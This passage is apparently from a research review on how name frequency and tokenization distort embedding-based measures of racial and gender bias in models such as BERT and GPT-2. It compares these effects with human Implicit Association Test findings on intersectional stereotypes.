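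If the same is true of first names, BERT may not fully distinguish Black women's names from Black men's, which could produce a null result within one race. A cosine difference of .028 is small, but these country names occur about 75,000 times each on average in BERT's training text. The typical Black woman's name occurs only about 1,600 times in Wikipedia, so the effect on names could be larger.

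More training text did not close the gap between countries. A multilingual BERT also trained on Wikipedia in 104 other languages was right for 15% of low-income countries and 29% of high-income ones. Training BERT further on 1,000 sentences for each of 20 countries worked better. It raised performance by 13% for those countries but lowered it by 3% for the rest. A similar experiment with Black women's names would directly test the representation-gap explanation. If the link to female words appeared after a few thousand extra sentences, its earlier absence was probably due to a lack of data.

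### How frequency distorts the cosine

A name's frequency also affects its cosine similarity to other words, regardless of what a model has learned about the name. Valentini and colleagues trained static embeddings on shuffled text in 78 configurations, and common words tended to lie close together in all of them.

They also tested a measure of ethnicity, a word's closeness to "african" minus its closeness to "european". They varied the frequency of "european" from about 10,000 occurrences to a million by deleting or duplicating sentences, while "african" stayed at about 230,000. As with "he" and "she", common words in GloVe moved towards whichever of "african" and "european" was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the other. Rare names and common names could therefore get different ethnicity scores even if they were used in the same way.

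BERT's distortion is in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues studied pairs of sentences that contain the same word. For the most frequent words, human judges said the word had the same meaning in 54% of the pairs, but a cutoff on BERT's cosine similarity classified only 25% that way. For pairs of different words, cosine similarity also fell as the two words' average frequency rose, after the researchers controlled for human ratings of similarity.

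Frequency is therefore a poor explanation for Lepori's reversal, in which female words lie closer to Black men's names than to Black women's. Black men's names are much more common in Wikipedia, so this distortion should lower their cosines with female words. However, the effect is modest, and Lepori used rank correlations between vectors instead of cosines. The way the tokenizer splits the names could still have caused the reversal.

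*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* recommends counting words directly instead of comparing vectors. Its alternative uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a name x and attribute sets A and B, the score is

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

P(x | A) is the probability of finding the name near a word from set A. The name's overall frequency cancels out of the ratio. In shuffled text, the scores did not clearly depend on frequency, although they leaned slightly male throughout.

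Although cancelling the frequency makes PMI scores fairer on average, the score for a rare name is still very uncertain. Suppose that a name occurs three times near pleasant words and once near unpleasant ones, and that the two sets of words are equally common. The ratio is 3, but one more unpleasant sentence would halve it to 1.5. For a name with counts of 300 and 100, the extra sentence would barely change the ratio.

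### Bias scores across US cities

The clearest case of frequency passing for bias is the study of tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas by van Loon and colleagues. Most areas had too few tweets for a good model of their own. The researchers therefore trained one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They compared the resulting WEAT scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with asterisks for significance at the 0.05 level:

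| Measure | No controls | Controlling for share of Black residents | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Van Loon and colleagues attribute the pattern to where people live. In areas with few Black residents, Twitter users seldom write Black names, so the names' embeddings end up closer to those of the unpleasant words, which are also relatively rare. This raises the WEAT score even if nobody there writes about Black people more negatively.

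This also explains the negative signs in the table. A high WEAT score mostly indicates that an area has few Black residents, and such areas have less segregation and less racial resentment in surveys. Their average implicit bias is higher, perhaps because the average includes Black IAT participants, who tend to show less anti-Black bias and are fewer in these areas.

The study doesn't establish that the WEAT measures only how rare Black names are. After the control for name frequency, the coefficients shrink but don't reach zero. With 214 areas, the margin of error is at least 0.13 in either direction, so a coefficient of 0.06 is compatible with no relationship or with one of nearly 0.2. For segregation, the coefficient is −0.12 both with the control for name frequency, where it is not significant, and with a set of standard demographic controls, where it is significant.

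The study also explains only differences between areas, not the overall level of the score. All 214 models started from the same vectors. If American tweets in general associated White names with pleasant words, every area's model would inherit that association, and comparing areas would not reveal it. The large race effect in GloVe could therefore include both a frequency effect and a real association.

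### A few articles or one famous person

Rare names also have less stable vectors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues developed a way to estimate how a WEAT score would change if a given document were removed from the training text. They applied it to GloVe vectors trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, using the test that measures how strongly science and the arts are associated with male and female words. When they removed sets of articles and retrained the model, the changes in the score closely followed their estimates (r² of at least .985).

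Removing the most influential 0.07% of the articles reversed the sign of the score. Many of these articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Rarer words shifted more when articles were removed, and frequency accounted for about 83% of the variation in these shifts. The shifts that Brunet and colleagues measured can go in either direction, so they don't show that rare words are the most biased, although Wolfe and Caliskan cite the work as evidence for this.

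Removing a randomly chosen set of articles changed the score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, so an ordinary corpus doesn't give meaningless results. But retraining on the same text with a different random seed also changed the effect size (d), with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the newspaper and 0.15 for a small Wikipedia corpus. The word lists tested contain mostly common words, so the variation could be larger for a list of rare names. A permutation test doesn't account for this variation because it treats the vectors as fixed.

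A name can also be common in the training text for reasons that have little to do with most people who have it. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested which word language models predicted after a first name. After "Donald" alone, the largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The probability was 99.0% when the name followed the opening of a news report, and still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald".

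These associations also affected the text the models generated. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue sentences such as "Donald is a" and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. In the largest GPT-2, the average score for negative sentiment was .546 for Donald and .509 for Barack, compared with .331 across all the names.

How often a model completes a first name with a well-known person's surname depends heavily on its training text. After the opening of a news report, the largest GPT-2 predicted the surname of a person in the news for 62% of the first names tested. The original GPT, which was trained on fiction, did so for 7%. A model trained on Wikipedia was better at completing the names of historical figures than those of people in the news.

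Most of the names in this experiment were among the 200 most popular in the United States, and Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are not broadly representative. A famous person could matter more for a rarer name, because fewer of its mentions refer to anyone else. If most occurrences of a Black name in the training text refer to one athlete or singer, its vector will reflect that person's profession and reputation. With lists of only 8 or 15 names, two or three such names could noticeably change an effect size. Matching names on frequency doesn't prevent this, because a name with 1,500 mentions of one celebrity would match a name with 1,500 mentions of different people.

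### Counts for newer models

Frequency seems to have only a small effect on models' answers after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) compared the 200 most common and 200 least common names in 139 years of US birth records by inserting them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. After fine-tuning, GPT-2, BERT and a variant of BERT called RoBERTa were about equally accurate with both lists. The lists differed by only 1% to 2% in how consistently their names led a model to the same answer. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) controlled for frequency and tokenization and found that race and gender still affected models' behaviour on this kind of question.

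Birth records are only a rough guide to how often a name appears in training text. Few Americans are called Barack, but the name is common in news articles. Researchers who study current models often have to rely on population records anyway, because most developers don't release their training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, analysed nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register. They matched names by how often they appeared in the register, and note that they could not observe how often each name appeared in a model's training data.

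Researchers can count names directly when a model's training data is open. Ai2 (2025), the institute that develops the open Olmo models, describes a project led by Yuan He at Oxford that counted people's names in Dolma, Olmo's training corpus. The project gave Olmo pairs of sentences that state the same fact in a different order, such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" and the reverse. Olmo often preferred one order, depending on how often the names occurred in Dolma.

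*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labels to count people in a large set of captioned images. About 28% of the people appeared to be White, roughly four times as many as appeared to be Black. But these counts don't measure how often the name Latisha appears in a language model's training text.

Researchers could use Dolma to repeat the Wolfe and Caliskan study while controlling for more of these problems. They could choose Black and White women's names that appear equally often in Dolma, exclude names that mostly refer to one famous person, and run the association tests on Olmo. If the asymmetric result disappeared, unequal frequency would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause would have to be how the tokenizer splits the names, what people write about those who have them, or the test itself.

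## How models split names into pieces

BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's can split it into "N" and "ancy", as An and Rudinger point out. BERT therefore has a vector just for "Nancy", which training adjusted whenever the name appeared. GPT-2 then represents the name with two pieces that also appear in other words. Tokenizers split Black women's names far more often than White men's, so a test that compares names may also be comparing whole words with fragments.

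Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, mostly by collecting the most frequent character sequences in a large body of text. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with what remains. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. It also treats the space before a word as part of the word, so a name can stay whole in "This is Nancy" but be split in "Nancy is here".

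### From several vectors to one

An association test needs one vector for each name, so Wolfe and Caliskan averaged the vectors of each name's pieces. They then computed the cosine similarity between that average and each attribute word's vector.

The cosine of an average vector can differ from the average of the cosines. Suppose a name's two pieces have the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), and "love" has the vector (1, 0). The pieces have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with "love", which average 0.7. The average of the two pieces' vectors is (3.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.99 with "love", because the second entries nearly cancel while the first entries are both positive.

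Something similar could happen in BERT, where all the vectors share a common direction. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part of equal length, and that the individual parts are unrelated. Two whole words then have a cosine of .50. Averaging the vectors of two pieces keeps the shared part but halves the squared length of the individual part. The cosine then rises to .58 between a two-piece name and a whole word, and to .67 between two names of two pieces each. The real increase is probably smaller, because BERT computes each piece's vector partly from the other pieces, so the individual parts are not independent.

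*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) found this pattern in ordinary English words. Two split words generally had a higher similarity than two whole ones. The paper also compared the similarities with WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Similarities for split words often matched WordNet less closely than those for whole words, but among nouns with several meanings they matched it more closely.

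Frequency complicates this comparison too. Among nouns with one meaning, the words in the whole-word pairs were typically about 160 times as common as those in the split-word pairs. Garí Soler and colleagues therefore built a second set in which the ratio was about four. They left out proper nouns, so their results may not carry over to first names.

A general rise in cosines would largely cancel out in a WEAT, but not in Lepori's test, which uses no male words.

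### Which names stay whole

Wolfe and Caliskan ran the tokenizers of four models on their list of names from mortgage applications. The table gives the share of names in each group that the tokenizer kept whole:

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .619 | .563 | .308 | .081 |
| GPT-2 | .535 | .438 | .211 | .541 |
| T5 | .328 | .219 | .122 | .027 |
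| XLNet | .590 | .531 | .262 | .162 |

In BERT, a Black man's name is about seven times as likely to be a single token as a Black woman's. Among White names, a man's is only twice as likely as a woman's. Most of this follows from how often the names occur, since frequency has a correlation of .835 with being a single token in BERT.

The GPT-2 figure for Black women, .541, is probably a mistake. It is the highest in its row, yet Wolfe and Caliskan write that every model keeps White men's names whole most often. They also write that fewer than 10% of Black and Hispanic women's names are whole in most of the models. A misplaced decimal point would explain the conflict, because .054 would make both statements true. Wolfe doesn't mention the figure in a later erratum.

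An and Rudinger's data are also evidence against it. They looked for up to 30 Black women's names of each token length in a large file of US voters. They found only 12 names that GPT-2 keeps whole, but reached the limit of 30 for names it splits into two pieces and again for names it splits into three. So at most 12 in 72, or 17%, of the Black women's names in their data were whole.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out names that a tokenizer splits. For its BERT version of the WEAT, *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* removed every target word missing from BERT's vocabulary. It also repeated the test on GloVe with the shortened lists to check whether removing words changed the p-value. On the mortgage list, this rule would remove 92% of Black women's names but only 38% of White men's. The remaining Black women's names would be the most common ones, which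 may not be typical of the group.

### Names with the same number of pieces

The race and gender associated with a name are correlated with the number of pieces a model splits it into, so An and Rudinger varied one of these three factors at a time and kept the other two the same. They used 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of pieces (one, two or three). They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, each with one right answer out of three.

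The researchers created new wrong answers by having a language model replace a few words in the right answers to 50 questions. They then counted how often a version of BERT that they had fine-tuned on such questions chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With Nichelle in the question, it chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", a success rate of about 3.4% for that word. (The paper reports 3.28%, which doesn't match these counts.) They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of 736 success rates.

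To compare two groups, An and Rudinger averaged the profiles of three random names from each and assigned every name to the group with the nearer average. This method would be right about half the time if the model treated the groups alike, but for nearly all pairs of groups it was right almost every time. It perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names when BERT kept both whole, so splitting can't be the only reason the model treats them differently. It also separated Black women's names with one piece from those with three, so race and gender aren't the only reasons either. One exception was Asian names with one piece, where men's and women's profiles were indistinguishable. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were similar but weaker.

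With 736 success rates per name, many tiny but consistent differences could separate two groups perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't mean that the differences are large. Accuracy also doesn't show which group the model treats worse. *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (An, 2025) gives some evidence on this. In a BERT model that An had adjusted to reduce racial bias, wrong answers with "violent" still succeeded more often for Black women's names, and those with "outgoing" more often for White women's. That comparison didn't hold the number of pieces fixed.

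An and Rudinger also didn't match the groups on corpus frequency. Single-token names are more common than split ones, so a difference between one-piece and three-piece names could come from frequency. Two-piece and three-piece names have similar frequencies, so comparing them better isolates the effect of splitting.

Rebalancing the names in the fine-tuning data hardly helped. An and Rudinger replaced the names in the training questions with names drawn evenly from all their groups, which made the training set 16 times larger. Even though the new names came from the same lists as the test names, BERT still treated the groups differently after fine-tuning. They conclude that the differences come mainly from pretraining, the earlier training on general text. It is still unknown whether rebalancing that text would work better.

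### Half a million names and 12 tokenizers

Newer models have larger vocabularies, but they still split most names. Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names through the tokenizers of 12 models, including GPT-5, Llama and Qwen. Some of the models share a tokenizer, so there are eight distinct patterns of splitting. A name counted as whole if at least one of eight versions, with different capitals and with or without a space in front, was a single token. 23,095 names are whole in at least one model and 4,052 are whole in all 12.

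For comparisons between groups, they used 7,469 names that at least 100 registered voters in Florida had, and that mostly belonged to one race and one gender:

| Names | Whole in at least one tokenizer | Whole in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 12.1% | 1.4% |

Nayeem and Rafiei then controlled for how common each name was in the register and how many letters it had. The odds that at least one tokenizer kept a name whole were still only 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.50). The odds were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's.

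The odds that a name is whole are the share of whole names divided by the share of split ones. For White women's names, the odds are 35.1 / 64.9, or 0.54. Multiplying by 0.42 gives odds of 0.23, so if Black women's names were as common and as long as White women's names, about 19% of them would be whole instead of 12.1%. Frequency in the register and length account for some of the gap, but most of it remains.

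On the mortgage list, BERT keeps Black men's names whole almost as often as White men's, but in the Florida sample, the newer tokenizers keep Black men's names whole less often than White women's. The choice of names may explain this difference better than the age of the tokenizers. Nayeem and Rafiei required at least 70% of the people with a name to be of one race, a stricter rule than Wolfe and Caliskan's, which favours more distinctive names. A study can't assume that most of its Black men's names stay whole because another study's did.

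### Whole and split names in matched pairs

To test whether splitting is associated with a difference inside the model, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names, 25 for each of eight groups defined by race and gender. In each pair, one name is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the other is split into two or three pieces in all three. Both names come from the same group, so the pairs compare whole names with split names, not Black names with White names. The two names are also similar in length, in how common they are in the register and in how strongly they are associated with their race and gender.

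Each name went into a prompt that described a person's role and record and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei read the model's probabilities for a short list of adjectives at a middle layer, before the model had finished computing its answer. They multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results:

$$S(\text{name})=\sum_a P(a\mid \text{name})\,w_a$$

For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For a medical assessment, the signs are reversed, so "worried" counts as positive because it indicates more concern about the patient. The weights come from a general sentiment dictionary and are sometimes odd. For example, "outstanding" has a weight of 2.03, less than "competent" at 2.92.

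They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half to measure the gap, which is the whole name's score minus the split name's. The last column uses the same score at the model's output, where it chooses the next word:

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, promise | .366 | .026 | .001 | .131 | −.027 |
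| Hiring, competence | .200 | .013 | .004 | .072 | −.100 |
| Medical, concern | .170 | .004 | .004 | .059 | −.213 |
| Lending, trustworthiness | .154 | .002 | −.003 | .051 | .081 |

At the middle layer, whole names score higher on average in all four tasks. The fellowship gap of .131 is equivalent to moving about three percentage points of probability from "promising" to "excellent". But Qwen contributes more than 90% of the total on every task, so the averages mostly reflect Qwen. Llama's gaps are small but consistently positive. Ministral's are close to zero, and its lending gap is slightly negative.

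The choice of layer also matters. In a second analysis with eight models and a different list of adjectives, Nayeem and Rafiei read Qwen at layer 30 instead of layer 18. Its medical gap rose from .170 to .984, and its lending gap fell from .154 to −.070, which is not significantly different from zero. Across the eight models, 23 of the 32 gaps were positive.

At the output, the average gaps for hiring and medical concern change sign, and the fellowship gap is no longer significant. In hiring, seven of the eight models have a significant gap in favour of split names. Black names are split more often, so if splitting caused these gaps, it would tend to raise Black names' competence scores in hiring. The middle-layer results therefore can't establish that splitting makes a model's final answers less favourable to Black names.

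Nayeem and Rafiei also changed the models' internal vectors directly, pushing one name's vector towards a favourable concept and the other's away from it. The models' later choices between the two people usually shifted as expected. The concept can therefore affect a choice when researchers push on it strongly, but the natural difference between whole and split names may be too small to do the same.

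The design also can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of exposure in training, as Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge. Tokenizers give single tokens to sequences that are common in text. If two names are equally common among voters but only one is a single token, that one is probably more common in text, perhaps because a celebrity has it or because it is also a place or an ordinary word, like Austin or Chase. Pairing a single-token name with a split one therefore tends to select names that differ in exposure, even when they are matched on the voter register.

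A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same text but with different vocabularies, so that a name is whole in one and split in the other. Both models would then have the same exposure to the name, and only the splitting would differ.

### Could splitting explain the reversed BERT result?

Splitting may explain why Lepori found that female words lie closer to Black men's names than to Black women's. BERT keeps 56.3% of Black men's names whole but only 8.1% of Black women's. If whole names lie closer than split names to common whole words such as "mother", the men's names would be closer to female words for a reason unrelated to gender. This explanation is inferred from separate studies, and no published experiment has tested it.

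White names are a problem for this explanation. BERT also splits White women's names more often than White men's, but their result comes out as expected, with the women's names closer to female words. A rough calculation shows how serious the problem is. Let g be the number of places in Lepori's ranking by which BERT's information about gender brings women's names closer to female words. Let s be the number of places that a name gains by being whole. Women's names are then closer by

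$$g-s\,(r_{\text{men}}-r_{\text{women}})$$

where r is the share of names that BERT keeps whole. White women's names are 96 places closer than White men's, and Black women's names are 56 places further away than Black men's. With Wolfe and Caliskan's rates, this gives

$$96=g_W-0.311\,s,\qquad -56=g_B-0.482\,s$$

If BERT had equally good information about gender for White and Black names, s would have to be about 890 places, which is impossible in a ranking of 435 pairs. If BERT had no information about gender for Black names, s would be only about 116. At these rates, splitting could produce the reversal only if BERT's gender information were also weaker for Black names, which is a representation gap.

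The mortgage-list rates may not fit Lepori's lists, however. His White women's names include Emily, Anne, Amy and Emma, which are much more common than the typical name in the mortgage data. BERT may keep nearly all of them whole, along with nearly all the White men's names. Splitting would then have no effect on the White result, and g would be 96 for White names. If g were also 96 for Black names, splitting would have to account for the whole difference of 152 places between the two results. At the mortgage-list rates, s would have to be about 315. Even if BERT kept every Black man's name whole and split every Black woman's, s would have to be 152, which is possible but very large for the effect of splitting alone.

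The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the simple model of averaging, split names lie closer to common words than whole names do, which would work against the reversal. Using the vector of only one piece could have a different effect. Five of the 13 Black women's names in Lepori's test begin with "La", and if BERT splits them after those letters, the first piece would carry little information about gender. Lepori doesn't report how BERT split the names or how he combined the pieces.

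Averaging the pieces of a name doesn't, in general, remove gender information from BERT's vectors. An placed 622 names in 1,000 contexts, averaged the vectors of each name's pieces, and trained a simple classifier on the results. The classifier predicted gender correctly for 85.6% of the 208 test names, getting about 30 wrong. But An doesn't break the result down by group. About 52 of the test names would have been Black names, and guessing their gender at random would produce about 26 errors. The overall accuracy is therefore compatible with BERT having no usable gender information about Black names.

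Researchers could test the splitting explanation with existing names. An and Rudinger found 30 Black women's names that their version of BERT keeps whole and 30 White women's names that it splits in two, which is more than the 13 per group that Lepori's test needs. If the reversal disappeared for the unsplit Black women's names and appeared for the split White women's names, splitting would be the likely cause, provided that the names in the two lists were about equally common in the corpus. If unsplit Black women's names still lay further from female words than unsplit Black men's names did, splitting could not be the main explanation.

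## What names signal to people

Unfamiliar names were a problem in psychology before anyone tested a language model with them. The Implicit Association Test used names such as Latoya and Wendy, and most Americans know the White names better than the Black ones. Critics argued that people might pair White names with pleasant words simply because they had met those names more often. The objection was plausible because people tend to like neutral things more after repeated exposure.

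### Familiar names

Dasgupta, McGhee and colleagues (2000), in *Automatic Preference for White Americans*, tested this objection with 75 students. The students first did two recognition tasks, in varying order. In one they had to tell eight White names from invented ones, such as Lesir and Lucena, and in the other they did the same with eight Black names. They averaged 711 milliseconds with 3% errors in the task with White names, and 928 milliseconds with 18% errors in the task with Black names, so the Black names were clearly less familiar to them.

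The students then took the IAT twice, once with these names and once with photographs of Black and White strangers. With names, they were 140 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did (effect size 0.93). With faces, the difference was 81 milliseconds (effect size 0.53). Familiarity can't explain the result for faces, because the students knew none of them. It may explain why the effect was larger with names, although Dasgupta and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as the people in the photographs being attractive and well dressed.

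The researchers also used a regression to estimate the effect for a student who recognised Black and White names equally fast. The estimate was 92 milliseconds, about two-thirds of the full effect. It is less certain than the result for faces because, judging by the published statistics, such a student would be about two standard deviations from the average, where the regression had hardly any data. Noise in the recognition speeds would also make the fitted line too flat. If half of the variation in those speeds were noise, the true line would be twice as steep, and the estimate would fall to about 44 milliseconds.

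Ottaway, Hayden and Oakes (2001) chose Black, Hispanic and White names that were equally common and that people rated as equally familiar. White participants still favoured the White names. In *The First Ontological Challenge to the IAT* (2003), Dasgupta, Greenwald and Banaji describe an experiment in which the preference for White names was larger when the Black and White names were equally common than when the White names were common and the Black names rare. That experiment was left out of the published article after peer review, so it deserves less weight. The 2003 paper also cites a study in which Americans preferred obscure American presidents to well-known Russian ones.

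These results rule out unfamiliar names as the whole explanation, but differences in how much the categories stand out could still contribute. Rothermund and Wentura (2004), in *Underlying processes in the implicit association test*, used neutral categories that differed only in how much they stood out, and found that this difference could produce IAT effects. If Black names and unpleasant words both stand out, people may find it easier to press the same key for both. Matching the names on familiarity would not remove this effect if the category "Black" itself stands out.

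### Why matching works less well for models

During an IAT, the labels "Black" and "White" stay on the screen. A student who has never met anyone called Latoya can still sort the name as Black and respond to it as a member of that category. *Intersectional Implicit Bias* (Connor, Weeks and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which changing the labels reversed the result. Participants saw Black athletes and White politicians. Their scores favoured the politicians when they sorted the people by race, but favoured the athletes when they sorted the same people by profession.

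An embedding test doesn't label names by race or gender, so any link between Latoya and a race or gender has to come from the name's own vector or from the sentence around it. Unfamiliarity with a name therefore distorts a model's results more than a person's, because the person can rely on the category label.

Researchers can't give a text model the equivalent of a stranger's face, because a name that is absent from the training text has no vector of its own. The closest substitutes are phrases such as "Black woman". Matching names by how familiar people find them doesn't solve the problem either, because equally familiar names can still differ in corpus frequency and in how the tokenizer splits them.

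The human experiments are still relevant to the explanation that models learn a real difference. If people favour White faces over equally unfamiliar Black faces, their writing may contain an association that doesn't depend on how rare the names are. The experiments can't show how much of a model's score comes from that association and how much from the rarity of the names.

### Testing one group at a time

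The ordinary IAT compares two groups, so it can't separate a link between White and pleasant from a link between Black and unpleasant. Single-target versions of the test use only one group. In the version Connor and colleagues used, participants press one key for good words and another for bad words. When a photograph of a person appears, they press the "good" key in some blocks and the "bad" key in others. Faster responses when photographs share the "good" key count as a positive evaluation of the people in them. The single-target test is the human counterpart of scoring one group's names separately in an embedding test.

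In one study, 371 students saw 54 photographs of Black, White and Asian men and women who also differed in age and apparent social class. The students took a separate test for each race. Connor and colleagues calculated a score for each photograph from the responses of the whole sample, then estimated how the scores depended on the person's characteristics:

| Comparison | Difference in score | p |
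|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.153 | < .001 |
| One standard deviation higher in social class | 0.038 | .02 |
| White minus Black | −0.054 | .16 |
| Asian minus Black | −0.041 | .28 |

The students responded more positively to women than to men, and to people who looked wealthier than to those who looked poorer. They did not favour White over Black people, and the margin of error suggests that any such preference was probably small. Yet on an ordinary race IAT, the same students showed a clear preference for White people, with an effect size of 0.75.

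Across five studies with 5,204 participants, the preference for women was the largest and most consistent. The preference for higher social class was smaller but also consistent, while the effect of race varied. The effect of race also varied by test in earlier work with children. In *Examining Children's Implicit Racial Attitudes Using Exemplar and Category-Based Measures*, Williams and Steele (2017) tested 359 White children aged 5 to 12. The children consistently favoured White over Black on the Implicit Association Test, but showed no automatic negativity towards individual Black faces on other tests.

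The likely reason is that an ordinary race IAT draws people's attention to race by making them sort by it, while the single-target test has them judge only whether a person is on the screen. In an embedding test, a name's vector doesn't depend on which other names are included, so the gap between two groups' average associations is always the difference between the separate averages. People's responses, however, do seem to depend on the comparison. A model whose Black names lean neither way may therefore resemble people on a single-target test, even if its score for the gap resembles their score on the IAT.

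Connor and colleagues found no consistent interactions between race, gender, class and age, and the preference for women did not reliably differ between Black and White people. If a model reproduced these evaluations, women's names would lie closer to pleasant words than men's, by about the same amount for both races. BERT's vectors for names in Reddit comments show this pattern, but the scores that Tan and Celis obtained from BERT-base with bare names favour women among White names and men among Black names. The human results therefore don't support treating that asymmetry as a copy of people's attitudes, although writers may describe groups in ways that reactions to photographs don't reveal.

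Reaction times are also noisy. Chequer and Quinn (2021) estimated that random error accounts for just over half of the variation in IAT scores, while stable differences between people account for less than a fifth. Averages over hundreds of people are much more reliable than individual scores, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the method itself introduces.

### Whether people think of women as White

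Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in 1989 with an example from a lawsuit against General Motors. As Connor and colleagues recount, the company hired disproportionately few Black women, but it employed enough White women and Black men to escape liability for either sex or race discrimination. Psychologists later applied the idea to how people think, claiming that people tend to picture a White woman when they hear "woman" and a man when they hear "Black."

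Experiments with faces support both parts. In the first study of *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes* (Lei, Leshin and Rhodes, 2020), participants were slower to classify Black women as women than to classify White or Asian women as women. *Gendered Races* (Galinsky, Hall and Cuddy, 2013) reports that people stereotyped Black people as more masculine than White people, and Asian people as more feminine. It also describes an experiment by Goff, Thomas and Jackson (2008) in which participants mistook the sex of Black women more often than that of White women.

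Johnson, Freeman and Pauker (2012), in *Race is Gendered*, found that when looking at faces, people were quicker to identify the sex of Black men and Asian women than of Black women and Asian men. They traced this partly to shared stereotypes and partly to facial features that the categories "Black" and "male" have in common. Only the stereotypes could affect a test that uses names instead of faces.

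In *Asian Men and Black Women Hold Weaker Race–Gender Associations*, Axt, Atwood and colleagues (2022) asked whether the effect depends on the participant's race. In their main study, 1,071 Americans sorted Black and East Asian faces as male or female by moving a computer mouse. A path that bends towards the wrong answer before reaching the right one indicates that the participant was drawn to both. The researchers measured this conflict in four ways for White, Black, East Asian and Hispanic participants. In 14 of the 16 resulting tests, the race of the faces affected how easily participants sorted men and women, in the expected direction.

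Participants' race made little difference by itself, but it mattered in combination with gender. Black women showed a weaker effect than Black men on all four measures, and Asian men showed a weaker effect than Asian women on three. These differences came mostly from faces of the participant's own race. A second study found the same overall pattern, which was stronger in 184 people in China than in 99 Asian Americans. The analyses by gender were not preregistered, so they need confirmation.

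The study included no White faces, so it can't test whether people picture women as White. The men's faces were also not perfectly matched. Raters had judged the Black men's faces more masculine than the East Asian men's by an average of 0.7 points, more than two standard deviations.

Another task in the main study most resembled a test of embeddings. Participants saw a Black or East Asian face for a fifth of a second, then classified a word such as "son" or "daughter" as male or female. The face's race had no detectable effect on their speed. Axt and colleagues suspect that participants responded to the face's gender and ignored its race. A test with family words can therefore miss race–gender stereotypes that people hold.

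### What a model should learn from such people

The two parts of the intersectional claim have different consequences for a model. Suppose that each name has a score for how much closer it lies to female words than to male ones. These scores are invented:

| Names | Women's | Men's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Black names, if "Black" is associated with men | 6 | −14 | 20 |
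| Black names, if "woman" is associated with White people | 6 | −10 | 16 |

An association between "Black" and "male" moves all Black names towards the male words, so the gap between Black women's and Black men's names stays the same, and a test within each race would show no asymmetry. An asymmetry would appear only if Black women's names moved more than Black men's, as they would if the model treated White women as the typical women.

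Jiang and Fellbaum found this kind of pattern in BERT, but too little training text about Black women's names could also have caused it.

Neither part easily explains Lepori's reversal, in which Black men's names lie closer to female words than Black women's names do. In the invented example, Black women's names would have to move by more than 20 points, the whole gap between the sexes, before the order reversed. People are slower to classify Black women, but they still classify most of them correctly, which is far from a reversal.

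Several other results would help distinguish a learned stereotype from a lack of information. A stereotype should also appear with phrases that contain no names, as Lepori's result for "woman" and White women does. It should persist for common Black women's names that the tokenizer keeps whole. Training on more text by similar writers should strengthen it or leave it unchanged. If the asymmetry disappeared under these conditions, that would be evidence for a representation gap rather than a stereotype.

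Asian names are a better test of the two explanations, which predict opposite results for them. People associate Asian with female, so a model that had learned their stereotypes should place Asian women's names at least as close to female words as White women's names. If the cause is instead that names are rare, uncommon Asian women's names should be only weakly linked to female words, as Black women's names are. An and Rudinger found that BERT could not separate Asian men's single-token names from Asian women's, which hints that the model lacks information about these names. However, they measured which wrong answers the model chose, not how feminine the names were.

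A model's associations also depend on who wrote its training text. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) reports results from 3.3 million Americans who took the race IAT online. The average effect size was 0.85 among White participants and −0.11 among Black participants, with positive scores favouring White people. Text written mostly by White Americans could therefore carry a stronger pro-White association than text written mostly by Black Americans. No single human score is the right benchmark for a model trained on a mixture of the two.

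### Class and age in the same names

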